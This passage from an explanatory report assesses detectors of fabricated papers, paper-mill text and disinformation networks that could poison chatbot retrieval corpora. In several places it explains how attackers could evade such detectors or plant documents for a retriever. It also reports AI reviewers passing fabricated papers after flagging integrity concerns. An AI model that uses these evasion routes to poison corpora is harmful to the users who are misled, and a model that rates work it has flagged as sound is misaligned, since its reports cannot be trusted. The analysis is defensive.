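There is good evidence that the detector relies mostly on the shape of the tables. Logistic regression using only table shape reached an AUROC of 0.963 on the GPT-4o test. The mismatch score, which Huang and colleagues call the key feature, reached between 0.637 and 0.794 on its own, depending on the observer. The number of rows in a table may depend heavily on the fixed template that Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4o, and it has little to do with whether anyone ran the experiment.

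The results on GPT-5.2 support the same conclusion. Adding the shape and number checks to the perplexity features raised logistic regression's detection of GPT-4o papers from 37.4% to 85.6%, but lowered its detection of GPT-5.2 papers from 17.3% to 6.1%. Part of that drop came from a threshold that was stricter in practice, since the false positive rate also fell. But AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold, fell too, which suggests that the added checks mostly capture patterns specific to GPT-4o.

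Language models now write up a lot of genuine research. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) describes a venue for AI-authored papers, and many researchers have a model format their results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied a benchmark in which AI agents submitted 135 research papers and an AI judge passed only 21 of them on integrity. A detector of machine authorship would flag those 21 along with the other 114. It would also miss invented numbers that a person typed into a table.

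Some of the 1,012 "human" papers were probably written with AI help too, which may have made the detector less likely to flag AI-assisted papers. A direct test would be to have GPT-4o write papers from real results and see how many the detector flags.

### Altered tables and other pools

An attacker who alters a real table would probably be much harder to detect than one who has a model write a whole paper. If someone copies a table and changes one system's accuracy from 84.1 to 88.1, only one digit differs, and the shape, labels and decimal places stay the same. Huang and colleagues did not test this, and their benchmark contains only papers that were fabricated throughout. They note that taking the median across tables can hide a single suspicious table in an otherwise normal paper.

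The software also has to extract the tables correctly, and it can fail on merged cells or complex page layouts. Filtering removed 106 of the 1,118 human papers originally collected but only 17 of the 993 fabricated ones. The benchmark may therefore be missing the human papers whose tables are hardest to extract, and the false positive rate could be higher on a corpus that includes them.

All the papers come from one research field. Tables in clinical papers look different because they include patient characteristics and confidence intervals, so a detector for a medical corpus would need new training data and a new threshold.

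Like the arithmetic checks, the method works better on whole papers than on retrieved passages, which may contain only part of a table or none. If the detector mainly recognises machine authorship, a developer who used it to screen papers in advance would also flag many papers with genuine results.

### Asking a model to judge the paper

An operator could instead give the whole paper to a language model and ask whether the results look real. Scientific conferences already rely partly on such judgments. According to Lee, the detection company Pangram Labs flagged 21% of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, as entirely AI-generated.

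*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested AI reviewers on papers that GPT-5 had written without running any experiments. Some papers exaggerated their improvements, some used flattering comparisons, and others relied on polished statistics or presentation. Three OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) scored each paper. Jiang and colleagues set the passing score so that the reviewers would accept real submissions at about the same rate as ICLR 2025, roughly 32%.

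At that passing score, the reviewers accepted between 32% and 67% of the fabricated papers, depending on the strategy. With a slightly lower passing score, they accepted between 49% and 82%. Papers with exaggerated improvements had the highest acceptance rate at both scores. No human reviewers took part, so these figures don't show how often a real conference would accept such papers.

The reviewers often flagged a problem and accepted the paper anyway. When o3 flagged an integrity concern, it still gave the paper a passing score in 26% to 52% of cases. When Jiang and colleagues added an explicit check for fabrication to the reviewers' instructions, the panel flagged more concerns, but the acceptance rate rose from 28% to 44%.

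They also measured how well the models detected fabrication, using 50 fabricated papers and 50 real ICLR submissions. The models either reviewed the paper and checked it for fabrication, or only checked it.

| Model and task | Fabricated papers flagged | Real papers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| o3, review and check | 82% | 45% |
| o3, check only | 98% | 84% |
| o4-mini, review and check | 0% | 8% |
| o4-mini, check only | 64% | 74% |
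| GPT-4.1, review and check | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, check only | 24% | 12% |

The best of these, o3 with a full review, would flag almost half of all honest papers. If 1% of papers were fabricated, fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct. That is worse than TAB-AUDIT's 4% on GPT-5.2 papers, although the two studies used different fabricated papers.

Newer reviewers are much better than these at a related task. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints from astrophysics and machine learning. The best systems found 91% of the numerical errors. On unaltered copies, fewer than 10% of most systems' flags were clearly false. But performance varied widely. Given the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of all the errors in the astrophysics papers and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%.

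The planted errors were ones a careful reader could check, such as percentages that add up to more than 100 or a figure in the abstract that differs from the one in the text, so this isn't a replication of *BadScientist*. A model that invents one set of results and reports it consistently leaves no such contradictions. Other recent evidence is less encouraging. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), AI reviewers missed errors, gave inflated scores and described figures they had not received.

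Even a better reviewer may miss a flaw if the paper contains no evidence of it. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested this on projects carried out by AI research systems. Half of the projects had flaws such as selective reporting or training on the test data. An AI auditor that had only the finished paper classified 51.4% of the projects correctly, which is close to guessing. With the code and run logs, it classified 74.0% correctly but wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, cite later figures from the same research of 53.7% and 81.5%.

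The researchers had planted some of the flaws by hand. When they changed a project to train on its test data, for example, they also edited the logs to show this, so the auditor could find the flaw there. Someone who invents results could instead have a model write code and logs that hide the invention, and the auditor's accuracy on such records is unknown.

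## A text classifier for paper-mill articles

Some detectors analyze only a paper's wording, not its results. Paper mills have to write quickly, so they often copy published articles or reuse their own sentences, and software can search for signs of either.

### Tortured phrases

Plagiarism software searches for runs of words that match earlier texts. People who copy published articles can get past it with text spinners, websites that break up those runs by replacing words with synonyms from a thesaurus. Spinners also change technical terms, so breast cancer becomes "bosom peril" and a random forest becomes "arbitrary timberland". Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021) named these expressions in *Tortured phrases*. They suspected then that advanced language models had produced them, but Cabanac now blames spinners. He publicly corrected a publisher's notice that had blamed a language model,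 according to Retraction Watch's *Correction to a retraction highlights tortured phrases have been around longer*.

The same three researchers, Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov, run the Problematic Paper Screener, a website that lists articles containing known tortured phrases. Their first description of it, *The 'Problematic Paper Screener' automatically selects suspect publications for post-publication (re)assessment* (2022), reported that a search for 276 phrases had found 1,694 papers. By 2025 the list of phrases had grown to more than 7,000 and the search covered about 130 million articles, according to *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector*, by Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues.

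The Problematic Paper Screener's *'Tortured Phrases' Detector* page lists an article only if it has at least five matches or one obvious one, such as "sign to clamor" for signal to noise. Only 3% of the articles with any match appear on the page. This strictness makes sense because an honest author might write a phrase like "enormous information", even though it is usually a garbled form of big data.

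*Problematic Paper Screener* (Cabanac, 2025) counted nearly 19,000 papers with five or more tortured phrases, about one in 7,000 of those searched. Journals had retracted only about 2,900 of them, according to *Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences* (2025).

People still have to check the flags, because the Screener can flag a paper that only quotes tortured phrases. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025) quotes so many that its author expected it to be flagged. Finding new phrases also takes human work. The best automatic method in *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature* (2024) found 87% of them, but about four in ten of its suggestions were wrong.

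A phrase list is easy to apply to an AI system's evidence pool, because a text search works as well on a short passage as on a whole paper. But it detects only rewording that produces tortured phrases. A language model asked to reword an article will normally keep "breast cancer", so a planted document written this way would contain none.

### Learning the templates

Mills also reuse their own text. Investigators have found suspected mill papers with identical layouts and nearly identical figure legends, as if someone had filled in a template with a different gene or cancer each time. In *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (*BMJ*, 2026), Scancar, Byrne and colleagues tested whether such templates extend to titles and abstracts.

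The researchers adapted BERT, a small language model often used to classify text. Their dataset contained 2,202 retracted cancer papers that the Retraction Watch database tagged as paper-mill products, and 2,202 presumably genuine papers. BERT can read only 512 tokens at a time, so they split each title and abstract into sentences and gave each sentence the same label as its paper.

To classify a new paper, the software estimates the probability that each sentence came from a mill paper, then averages these probabilities. For example, five sentences with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 would give the paper a score of 0.6. Scancar and colleagues also tried a version that accounted for sentence order, but it did no better.

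The researchers measured the model's errors on two sets of papers it had not seen in training. One was a held-out part of the Retraction Watch data. The other contained suspected mill papers from lists by image-integrity experts, who look for manipulated figures.

| Validation set | Mill papers flagged (sensitivity) | Controls left unflagged (specificity) |
|---|---|---|
| Internal: Retraction Watch | 239 of 276 (87%) | 263 of 275 (96%) |
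| External: image experts | 2,698 of 3,094 (87%) | 3,073 of 3,100 (99%) |

The model's internal accuracy was 91%, counting correct decisions on both mill papers and other papers. A statement from Queensland University of Technology, QUT (2026), reports that the model identified suspicious papers 91% of the time, but it missed 13% of the mill papers.

Scancar and colleagues also ran the classifier on 873 cancer papers in which earlier studies had found wrong or unverifiable genetic sequences or cell lines. It flagged 72% of them, although it had no information about those errors. This is good evidence that the classifier finds more than the papers that journals chose to retract. But many of the 873 come from gene research, where mills are especially active, so some of the flags may reflect the topic. Testing the classifier on sound papers about the same genes would have shown how many flags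 did.

### What a flag means

The classifier then screened 2,647,471 cancer papers published between 1999 and 2024 and flagged 261,245, or 9.87%. The share of flags that are correct depends on the base rate of mill papers, which nobody knows. An earlier estimate put it at 3% in biology and medicine, and it may be higher in cancer research. The next table gives the share of correct flags, called the positive predictive value, at base rates of 3% and 10%, with a sensitivity of 87%.

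| Share of papers from mills | Specificity 96% | Specificity 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71% | 91% |
| 3% | 40% | 73% |

Scancar and colleagues report only the first of these four figures, which is about 0.7. Even at that value, roughly 75,000 of the flagged papers would be honest.

The 9.87% isn't an estimate of how many papers come from mills, because it includes false alarms and leaves out the mill papers that the classifier missed. A standard formula corrects for both:

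true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

If the specificity is 96%, the false positive rate is 4% and the true share is (9.87 − 4) / (87 − 4), or 7.1%. If the specificity is 99%, the true share is 10.3%. The published confidence interval of 9.83% to 9.90% doesn't account for false positives or false negatives, so it makes the result look far more precise than it is.

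If the classifier's specificity on ordinary cancer papers were slightly lower, at 92.5%, the same 9.87% of papers flagged would mean that only 3% came from mills and that about three flags in four were wrong.

### The missing ordinary papers

Specificity could well be lower on ordinary papers, because Scancar and colleagues chose controls that were unlikely to come from mills, to keep undetected fakes out of the control group. About a third of the controls were from Sweden, Finland and Norway, which had no recorded paper-mill retractions. Another third came from four prestigious journals, such as *Cell*. Most of the rest were 600 of the most cited cancer papers from Taiwan, and 101 were papers from mainland China in the same four journals.

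The genuine papers used for training include almost no routine studies from less prominent settings, such as a study of a gene in stomach cancer written at a provincial hospital and published in a modest journal. A classifier trained this way could learn to flag routine topics or unpolished English. The external validation doesn't rule this out, because it used a new source of fakes but the same sort of genuine paper, with controls from the Nordic countries and the same four journals.

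The difference between the two specificities may mean that the classifier wrongly flags Taiwanese and mainland Chinese papers more often than others. These papers made up about 32% of the original controls, so they were probably about 88 of the 275 controls used for internal validation. If the other internal controls had the external set's false positive rate of 0.9%, they would account for only one or two of the 12 internal false positives. The remaining ten or so would come from those 88 papers, a false positive rate of about 12%. This is a rough inference from very few papers, and Scancar and colleagues considered their 39 false positives too few to show a pattern.

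The rate matters because 177,907 of the flagged papers, or 68%, have a first author at a Chinese institution. The classifier flagged 36% of Chinese cancer papers, compared with 2% of American ones. If it wrongly flagged 12% of honest Chinese papers, about 41,000 of its Chinese flags would be mistakes. Outside China it flagged 3.9% of papers, so its false positive rate there can't be much higher.

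Scancar and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have learned to associate Chinese scientific writing with fraud. They included the Taiwanese papers partly to prevent this. False positives were rare, and Chinese papers made up 90% of the mill papers the model missed, compared with 47% of the validation papers overall, which suggests to them that it doesn't flag Chinese papers too readily.

The comparison of 90% with 47% doesn't support that conclusion. The 90% covers only mill papers the classifier missed, while the 47% also covers the controls, few of which were Chinese. For the overall share to reach 47%, about nine in ten of the mill papers must have been Chinese. The classifier therefore missed Chinese mill papers about as often as others, but this doesn't show how often it flags honest Chinese papers. Scancar and colleagues suggest a better check, which is to verify a larger and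 more varied set of Chinese papers by hand.

When the same group used the classifier on 20 high-impact cancer journals, it flagged 4,085 of 33,159 papers, and other papers cited the flagged ones up to twice as often as the rest. In *论文工厂造假论文引用量是真论文的两倍，部分期刊影响因子被夸大*, written for China Science Daily, Xu Yue (许悦, 2026) reported that Adam Day, whose company Clear Skies sells research-integrity software, again raised the problem of false positives. Adrian Barnett, one of the classifier's developers, replied that some flagged papers might be genuine but that the sample was large enough for the overall trend to hold. A large sample reduces the effect of random errors, but it wouldn't help if the classifier tended to flag popular topics, which attract more citations anyway.

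### Whether fraud has a style

A classifier would be more useful if it could recognise fraud in general instead of known templates. In 2016 Markowitz and Hancock reported that fraudulent papers are harder to understand than genuine ones, a pattern they called linguistic obfuscation. In *Retractions Revisited*, Markowitz (2026) repeated the test with 800 papers retracted for fraud and 800 controls. Each control came from the same journal and year as the retracted paper it was paired with, and 98% of the pairs also shared a topic.

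The obfuscation score rises with jargon, abstract wording and causal terms such as "because", and falls with positive words and readability. Fraudulent papers scored higher on average, but only by 0.27 standard deviations. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a random fraudulent paper would score higher than a random genuine one about 58% of the time. Contrary to the expected pattern, the fraudulent papers were easier to read. Markowitz suggests this may be because mill papers are formulaic, but did not test the explanation.

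Fraudulent papers also used fewer adjectives, which statistically accounted for 86% of the difference in obfuscation. Markowitz interprets this as a lack of detail, because people who describe something that never happened have fewer details to draw on. But counting adjectives is a crude way to measure detail, and the analysis can't show what caused the difference.

The five obfuscation features classified 60.7% of papers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The best model used the frequencies of 9,087 words and word pairs and classified 75.6% correctly, with a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 74%. At a base rate of 10%, only a quarter of its flags would be correct. Markowitz concludes that the method is too weak for forensic use.

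The BERT classifier's accuracy was 91% to 93%, compared with 75.6% in Markowitz's study, and the choice of controls may explain part of the gap. Markowitz's fraudulent and genuine papers came from the same journals, so a model couldn't separate them by recognising the style of *Cell*. The comparison isn't exact, because Markowitz used different models and included many kinds of fraud, which don't share one set of templates. Markowitz also didn't match papers by their authors' countries, so even the 75.6% may partly reflect differences in English, and any general style of fraud is faint.

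### Using a classifier on other pools

A medical RAG system could run the BERT classifier directly, because many medical corpora contain titles and abstracts. An operator might have a person check the flagged cancer papers before adding them to the corpus. Removing every flagged paper would discard more than a third of Chinese cancer research, including an unknown number of genuine studies.

Even within cancer research, the classifier covers only part of such a corpus. Scancar and colleagues excluded clinical trials and literature reviews because they expect mills to use different templates for each type of paper. These documents matter most for questions about treatment. A retriever may also return only two or three sentences of an abstract, and an average over so few would be less reliable.

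A new poisoning campaign would be harder for a classifier to detect, because the classifier needs confirmed fakes of the same kind to learn from. Scancar and colleagues had thousands only because mills had been selling papers for more than a decade and journals had retracted many of them. Someone who plants five passages about a company's chief executive leaves no comparable set of examples. The second bixonimania preprint was eventually withdrawn, but that would have given a classifier only one example.

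An operator could generate fakes to train the detector, but the detector might then fail on text from another model, as TAB-AUDIT did. If an attacker plants many documents at once, their similarity to each other may be more useful for finding them than their similarity to earlier fakes.

The classifier also cannot test whether a claim is true. An attacker could reverse the conclusion of a genuine abstract. If that changed one sentence in ten, the other nine would keep their scores, and the average score could move by at most 0.1.

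### Adaptation and secrecy

Paper mills may have changed their writing. The share of cancer papers that the classifier flagged rose from about 1% in the early 2000s to a peak of more than 16% in 2022, and the number flagged then declined slightly in 2023 and 2024. Scancar and colleagues offer three possible explanations: publishers and researchers took action against the mills, the mills moved to new templates after the rise of generative AI, or PubMed, the database used in the study, had not yet listed all the recent papers.

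Publishers certainly acted against paper mills, as when Wiley retracted nearly 11,000 suspected mill papers and closed 19 journals after buying the publisher Hindawi. Missing records would lower the number of flagged papers, but would lower their share only if journals with many mill papers were slower to appear in PubMed. New templates would make the classifier miss more fakes, so the number of mill papers could still be growing while the number of flags fell. We can't tell these explanations apart from the flags alone. Measuring the classifier's sensitivity on confirmed mill papers from 2023 and 2024 would show whether it had become less effective.

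Scancar and colleagues expect mills to adapt, and to slow them down they have not released the trained model or its code. Three journals from a major publisher are using the classifier on submissions, and they don't tell authors when it flags a paper. Editors make the final decision and never reject a paper because of the flag alone.

Some evidence suggests that publicity changes how people write. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that "delve" became much less common in abstracts soon after researchers identified it in early 2024 as a word that ChatGPT overuses. But "significant", which ChatGPT also uses heavily, kept becoming more common. Most of the people writing these abstracts were presumably honest, and a paper mill would have a stronger reason to avoid a known signal.

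The Problematic Paper Screener, by contrast, publishes its list of phrases. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, many publishers use the list, and anyone can report a new phrase or a false alarm. A mill can read the list too, but it can't rewrite the papers it has already sold. A public detector can therefore remain useful for cleaning up old literature after it stops catching new submissions.

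Secrecy has drawbacks for honest researchers. Outsiders can't run the classifier on ordinary Chinese papers to measure its false positive rate, and an author who doesn't know their paper was flagged can't explain what might have caused it. Secrecy may not hold back a determined mill for long either. The retraction data and the original BERT model are public, and the *BMJ* article describes the training, so a skilled person could build a similar classifier and test drafts against it. Mills also submit the same manuscript to several journals at once, and could use the decisions to guess which templates still work.

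A chatbot's operator would find secrecy even harder to maintain. A paper mill may wait weeks or months for a journal's decision, but someone who plants a document in a public chatbot's corpus can ask the targeted question and see within seconds whether the chatbot gives the false answer.

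## Shared authors, references and images across fake papers

Fake papers from the same producer often share something besides their wording, such as a photograph or the editor who accepted them. Investigators can find these links without deciding whether any one paper is true, as long as they know who published what, where and when.

### Editors and retracted papers

In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale*, Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested whether some editors accept more papers that are later retracted than chance would explain. The journal *PLOS ONE* names the editor who handled each article, so they could count how many articles each of 18,329 editors had accepted and how many of those were retracted. The journal had published 276,956 articles since 2006 and retracted 702 of them, about one in 400.

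At that rate, an editor who accepted 100 articles should expect 0.25 retractions and has about a 0.2% chance of three or more. If all 18,329 editors had accepted 100 articles each, about 40 of them would have three or more by chance. The actual test therefore used each year's own retraction rate and a correction for the number of editors, meant to keep false flags to about 5% of all flags. It flagged 22 editors. The same test on articles with PubPeer comments, most of which report problems, flagged 33.

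Adding editors whose own submissions went to flagged editors unusually often brought the total to 45 people. They were 0.25% of the journal's editors and handled 1.3% of its articles, but 30% of its retracted ones. Those percentages imply that the journal has retracted about 6% of the articles they accepted, compared with 0.2% of those accepted by other editors. Removing all their articles from a corpus would mostly remove unretracted papers, though some of those may be undetected fakes.

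Between 2020 and 2023, one group of editors in four countries sent most of their own submissions to one another. *PLOS ONE* retracted more than half of the articles the group accepted, in nearly identical notices that cited "concerns about authorship, competing interests, and peer review". The journal had evidently noticed the series itself, so the test partly rediscovers what the journal had already found. The test also can't flag an editor until somebody has caught several of that editor's papers by other means.

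An editor's unusual record also doesn't prove dishonesty. Fraud is far more common in some subjects than others. The retraction rate peaked at about 4% in research on microRNAs and cancer, compared with about 0.1% for the gene-editing tool CRISPR, so an honest editor who handles microRNA papers will accept more fakes. Richardson and colleagues had enough data to check for this only in cell biology, where their conclusions held. In a small speciality, the same few honest people may also write and edit most of the papers. Fast acceptance is even weaker evidence. The test flagged 88 editors for accepting papers within 30 days unusually often, but one of the researchers, a former *PLOS ONE* editor, recalls that the journal once encouraged quick decisions.

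### Images in common

Shared images can connect papers that have no author, editor or journal in common. Richardson and colleagues collected PubPeer reports of the same image in different articles and built a network from them. If paper A shares an image with B, and B shares another image with C, all three belong to one group, even if A and C share no image. After they dropped groups of fewer than 30 articles, the network contained 2,213 articles in 20 groups, the largest with 622.

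They then used software to split the groups into clusters of closely linked articles. Nearly every cluster was concentrated in a few years and at a few publishers, as one would expect if a paper mill filled a batch of papers from one stock of images and placed the batch with a cooperative editor. But some of the concentration may reflect where people looked for duplicates, since someone who searches a single journal will mostly find links within it. A link also doesn't show which paper had the image first, so a cluster could include a paper from an honest laboratory whose image a mill copied.

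Richardson and colleagues also combined several experts' lists into a set of 32,786 suspected paper-mill articles. The annual number of these articles doubled every 1.5 years, compared with every 15 years for all scientific articles. Part of the rise could come from better detection, since the lists include only articles that someone has flagged.

Journals had retracted only 29% of the suspected articles that the researchers could match to a publication database. A chatbot operator who checks a corpus against a list of retractions would therefore leave most of them in.

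### References to papers that don't exist

Anyone can check whether a cited paper exists. In their *Lancet* letter *Fabricated citations*, Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) checked references in 2,471,758 biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. Of the initial 125.6 million references, they kept the 97.1 million that had an identifying number from PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers.

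Their software looked up each number and compared the title and other details on record with those in the reference. It discarded mismatches that came from errors in reading the file. A language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, then removed mismatches that looked like formatting differences, such as a shortened title. The software searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. A reference counted as fabricated if its title was in none of them, and as an ordinary error if the paper existed under a different number.

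The search found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. The rate rose to about one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 entries without seeing the software's verdicts and put its precision (positive predictive value) at 91%. About 360 of the 4,046 flagged entries would then be mistakes, a false positive rate of about four in a million across 97.1 million references. That low rate keeps the check reliable even though only about one reference in 24,000 is fabricated. At that base rate, almost everything flagged by the classifiers for tables and abstracts would be a false alarm.

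Topaz and colleagues did not measure their software's sensitivity, which may be low because the software skipped invented references that had no PubMed number. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), a separate audit of the scientific literature, gives a conservative estimate of 146,932 citations to works that do not exist in 2025.

Real research can contain invented references. In earlier studies that Topaz and colleagues cite, language models made up 30% to 69% of the references they gave on biomedical topics. A researcher who ran a real experiment and then pasted in a chatbot's suggestions would leave the same trace as a paper mill. The affected papers had an average of only 1.4 fabricated references each, which seems more like carelessness than wholesale invention, though the software may have missed others in the same papers. Topaz started the project after a journal told him that one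 of his own citations led to no source.

The audit can't distinguish careless use of AI from misconduct or paper-mill activity. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), which found invented references in about 300 papers from computational-linguistics conferences, declines to attribute them to misconduct. When filtering an AI system's corpus, the audit would be best used to correct or remove the invented references, because removing whole papers would often discard genuine results.

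Someone planting a document can also pass the check easily by citing real papers.

### Invented authors who keep turning up

Language models invent people too, and tend to invent the same ones. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, a preprint from the Samsung AI Center in Warsaw and the University of Warsaw, used this tendency to search for machine-written papers. They gave models from three families sets of 30 prompts, each asking for one or two fictional experts, and also asked Claude and Gemini for three.

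A version of Claude Sonnet from May 2025 used the name Elena Vasquez for an expert in about two-thirds of answers. When asked for a pair of experts, it gave Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen together 23% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash used the name Aris Thorne in 93% of answers, often with Lena Petrova. GPT models tended to use Elara Voss, with no second name regularly appearing alongside it.

Brzozowski and Chung then searched for these names on ResearchGate, a networking site for scientists, and found 436 publication records for which they could trace no real author. They also searched Zenodo, a repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, for two journal titles that had appeared alongside the invented names. Neither title has an exact match in Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications. The Zenodo search returned 1,661 records. Six were genuine papers from a real journal with a similar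 name, and the researchers classified the other 1,655 as fake.

These records are better evidence of intent than an invented reference is. They give publication dates from 2020 to 2023, but automatic timestamps show that 99% of them were registered in March and April 2026. An early date isn't suspicious by itself, because honest researchers also upload old papers. The six genuine records are examples of this, but they link to the publisher's version and the 1,655 don't. Carelessness seems unlikely to explain so many old dates in unregistered journals within two months. As of May 2026, the search engine Semantic Scholar had not indexed any of the records, so their reach was still limited.

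A list of invented names would miss most of these papers. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author on Zenodo, but she appeared on only 77 of the 1,655 papers, or 5%. The journal titles connected the other papers. The names also change as developers release new models. In the 2026 versions of Claude that Brzozowski and Chung tested, the Vasquez and Chen pair appeared in at most 3% of answers. Users can also avoid a model's usual names by supplying their own.

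Some real people are also called Elena Vasquez, and Brzozowski and Chung acknowledge that some of the authors they classified as invented may be real. Searching for combinations of names reduces this risk. Brzozowski and Chung compared pairs of surnames from names that models favour with pairs of similar surnames that models don't. The ordinary pairs appeared together on 2 to 11 ResearchGate pages a month, while the models' pairs reached 62 pages in April 2026. If real collaborators account for the same number of pages in both groups, they could account for up to about a fifth of those 62.

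### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, offers a test of whether link detection works outside academic publishing. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, exposed the network in *Portal Kombat* (2024). It linked at least 193 sites that had similar characteristics, relayed the same kinds of pro-Russian sources and produced no original content. As a result, one post on the messaging service Telegram can look like reports from dozens of outlets.

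CheckFirst's *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026) counts 15,046,455 articles on 88 websites in 47 languages, collected between June 2023 and October 2026. The EU sanctioned the company behind the network in July 2025, but the sites still publish about 18,000 articles a day.

Audits disagree about how much of this reaches chatbot users. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), a report for the company NewsGuard, found that ten chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time when asked about 15 false stories. According to The Decoder, the chatbots debunked the claims in 48% of answers and gave no clear verdict in 18%.

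Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found much less in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). They asked four chatbots 13 questions several times each, from Manchester and Bern. Of 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, usually while calling the claim unverified or disputed. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions, not publishing the full set and counting some claims the chatbots had flagged as disinformation. In their own test, 14 of the 34 citations came from five questions borrowed from NewsGuard. The other 20 came from five questions about details found only in Pravda stories, such as claims about biological laboratories in Armenia. The three questions about widely debunked claims produced no citations.

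They find little evidence of deliberate manipulation and conclude that chatbots cite these sites because of "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little. But data voids and manipulation are compatible explanations, because a network that publishes 18,000 articles a day will fill many voids whether or not anyone planned it. Either way, the risk for an operator is concentrated in questions where a chatbot has few other sources to compare.

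Newer chatbots still sometimes support claims from at least one other outlet. In July 2026 the think tank Demos reported on 3,000 answers from five models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, about one answer in six supported the claims and 52% refuted them.

The network's articles have also reached Common Crawl, a major source of training data. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's digital forensics team, DFRLab, found that Common Crawl contained about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages by November 2025, up from 37 pages a year earlier. The paper could not test whether a model had learned from them, because the large open model it used was trained before most of the pages existed.

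### Hosting, timing and copied text

Web pages may be connected by a shared server, owner or publishing system, by being published in the same bursts, or by text copied from one site to another. Unlike papers, they have no handling editor and usually no reference list to compare.

Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (2026) describes a website for a fake American think tank, funded by Israel and apparently meant to influence chatbots. The site published about a hundred reports in nine days, 73 of them within two days and none with a named author. An honest institute could produce a similar burst by moving its archive to a new website, so an investigator would also want to check whether the reports had appeared earlier elsewhere.

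Copied text is the easiest link to find and the one most likely to flag honest publishers. Hundreds of newspapers print the same agency story word for word, and companies pay to have press releases republished. DFRLab found such paid releases on sites that belong to Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public-relations firms that spread state media content under other names. A filter that removed every repeated article would delete much of the world's agency reporting. A better sign is a site that publishes only copies, as the Pravda sites do, because a local newspaper that runs agency stories normally has some reporting of its own.

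Once investigators have identified a network, an operator can block all its domains at once. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) did this with the Pravda network when filtering the training data for a multilingual language model. The same claims can still enter the corpus from sites that aren't on the blocklist. CheckFirst reports finding more than 1,900 links to Pravda sites in Wikipedia, and blocking the Pravda sites would not remove those Wikipedia pages.

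*SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a general list of propaganda domains identifies pages that support pro-Kremlin narratives. Trained coders read 2,183 search results in nine languages and judged whether each supported such a narrative. The list caught 35% of the supporting pages, and 43% of the pages it flagged were supporting. These figures imply that it also flagged about 10% of the other pages. Of the supporting pages it missed, 69% were on the sites of mainstream news outlets, governments, international organisations or fact-checkers.

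This shows that a list of bad sources is a poor substitute for reading the page. It doesn't test whether links can reveal a coordinated network, because the coders would count a column in an independent newspaper as supporting a narrative even if the columnist honestly believed that sanctions on Russia hurt Europe more.

### The cost of hiding a link

A language model can reword a planted document in seconds, but hiding the links between documents takes more work. The operator has to give each false identity its own website or account, its own hosting and a plausible history, then publish slowly enough to avoid a burst. One shared password or server can connect otherwise separate identities. The operator also can't control some of the evidence. For example, whoever uploaded the 1,655 Zenodo records could enter any publication date but couldn't change the timestamps.

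Operators do split their identities. DomainTools' *Doppelgänger / RRN Disinformation Infrastructure Ecosystem 2026* examines another Russian network, which spreads its sites across cloud providers such as Google and Amazon and uses services that hide the original servers. The sites' publishing software still showed signs of central management, such as accounts set up in a coordinated way.

Fraudsters in science can use real people's names instead of inventing them. Journalists in Estonia secured authorship of a finished paper for 800 dollars in 20 days, according to Daily Baltic's *Paper mills may influence what AI systems tell users* (2026). A buyer with a real university post and a publication record looks like any other co-author, and buyers from several countries on one paper can look like an honest international collaboration.

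Sellers also change journals. Richardson and colleagues tracked a business called ARDA that advertises guaranteed publication. Its list of journals grew from 14 in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. After the database Scopus dropped several of them for 2020 or 2021, ARDA removed those journals from its website in May 2021 and later added new ones. A blocklist of journals would have needed constant updating.

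These burdens matter most to someone who needs many documents. An attacker who wants to change the answer to one question may need only a few, and can place them on unrelated sites under different names. Little would then link the documents except their subject and their similarity to one another when a retriever returns them together.

Link detection also depends on information that many AI systems discard. A retrieved passage may come without its author, web address or publication date, and the standard PoisonedRAG passages never had any of the three. An operator who wants to use links has to store these details for every document when building the corpus, because they often can't be recovered from the passage later.

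## Finding coordinated documents among search results

If a retriever returns several planted passages that promote the same false answer, the passages will probably resemble one another, like papers written from the same paper-mill template. Several recent filters check for this resemblance after retrieval and before the model writes its answer. They don't require training on confirmed fakes, so they could catch a new poisoning campaign. But honest sources that report the same fact also resemble one another.

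### How GuardRAG chooses what to delete

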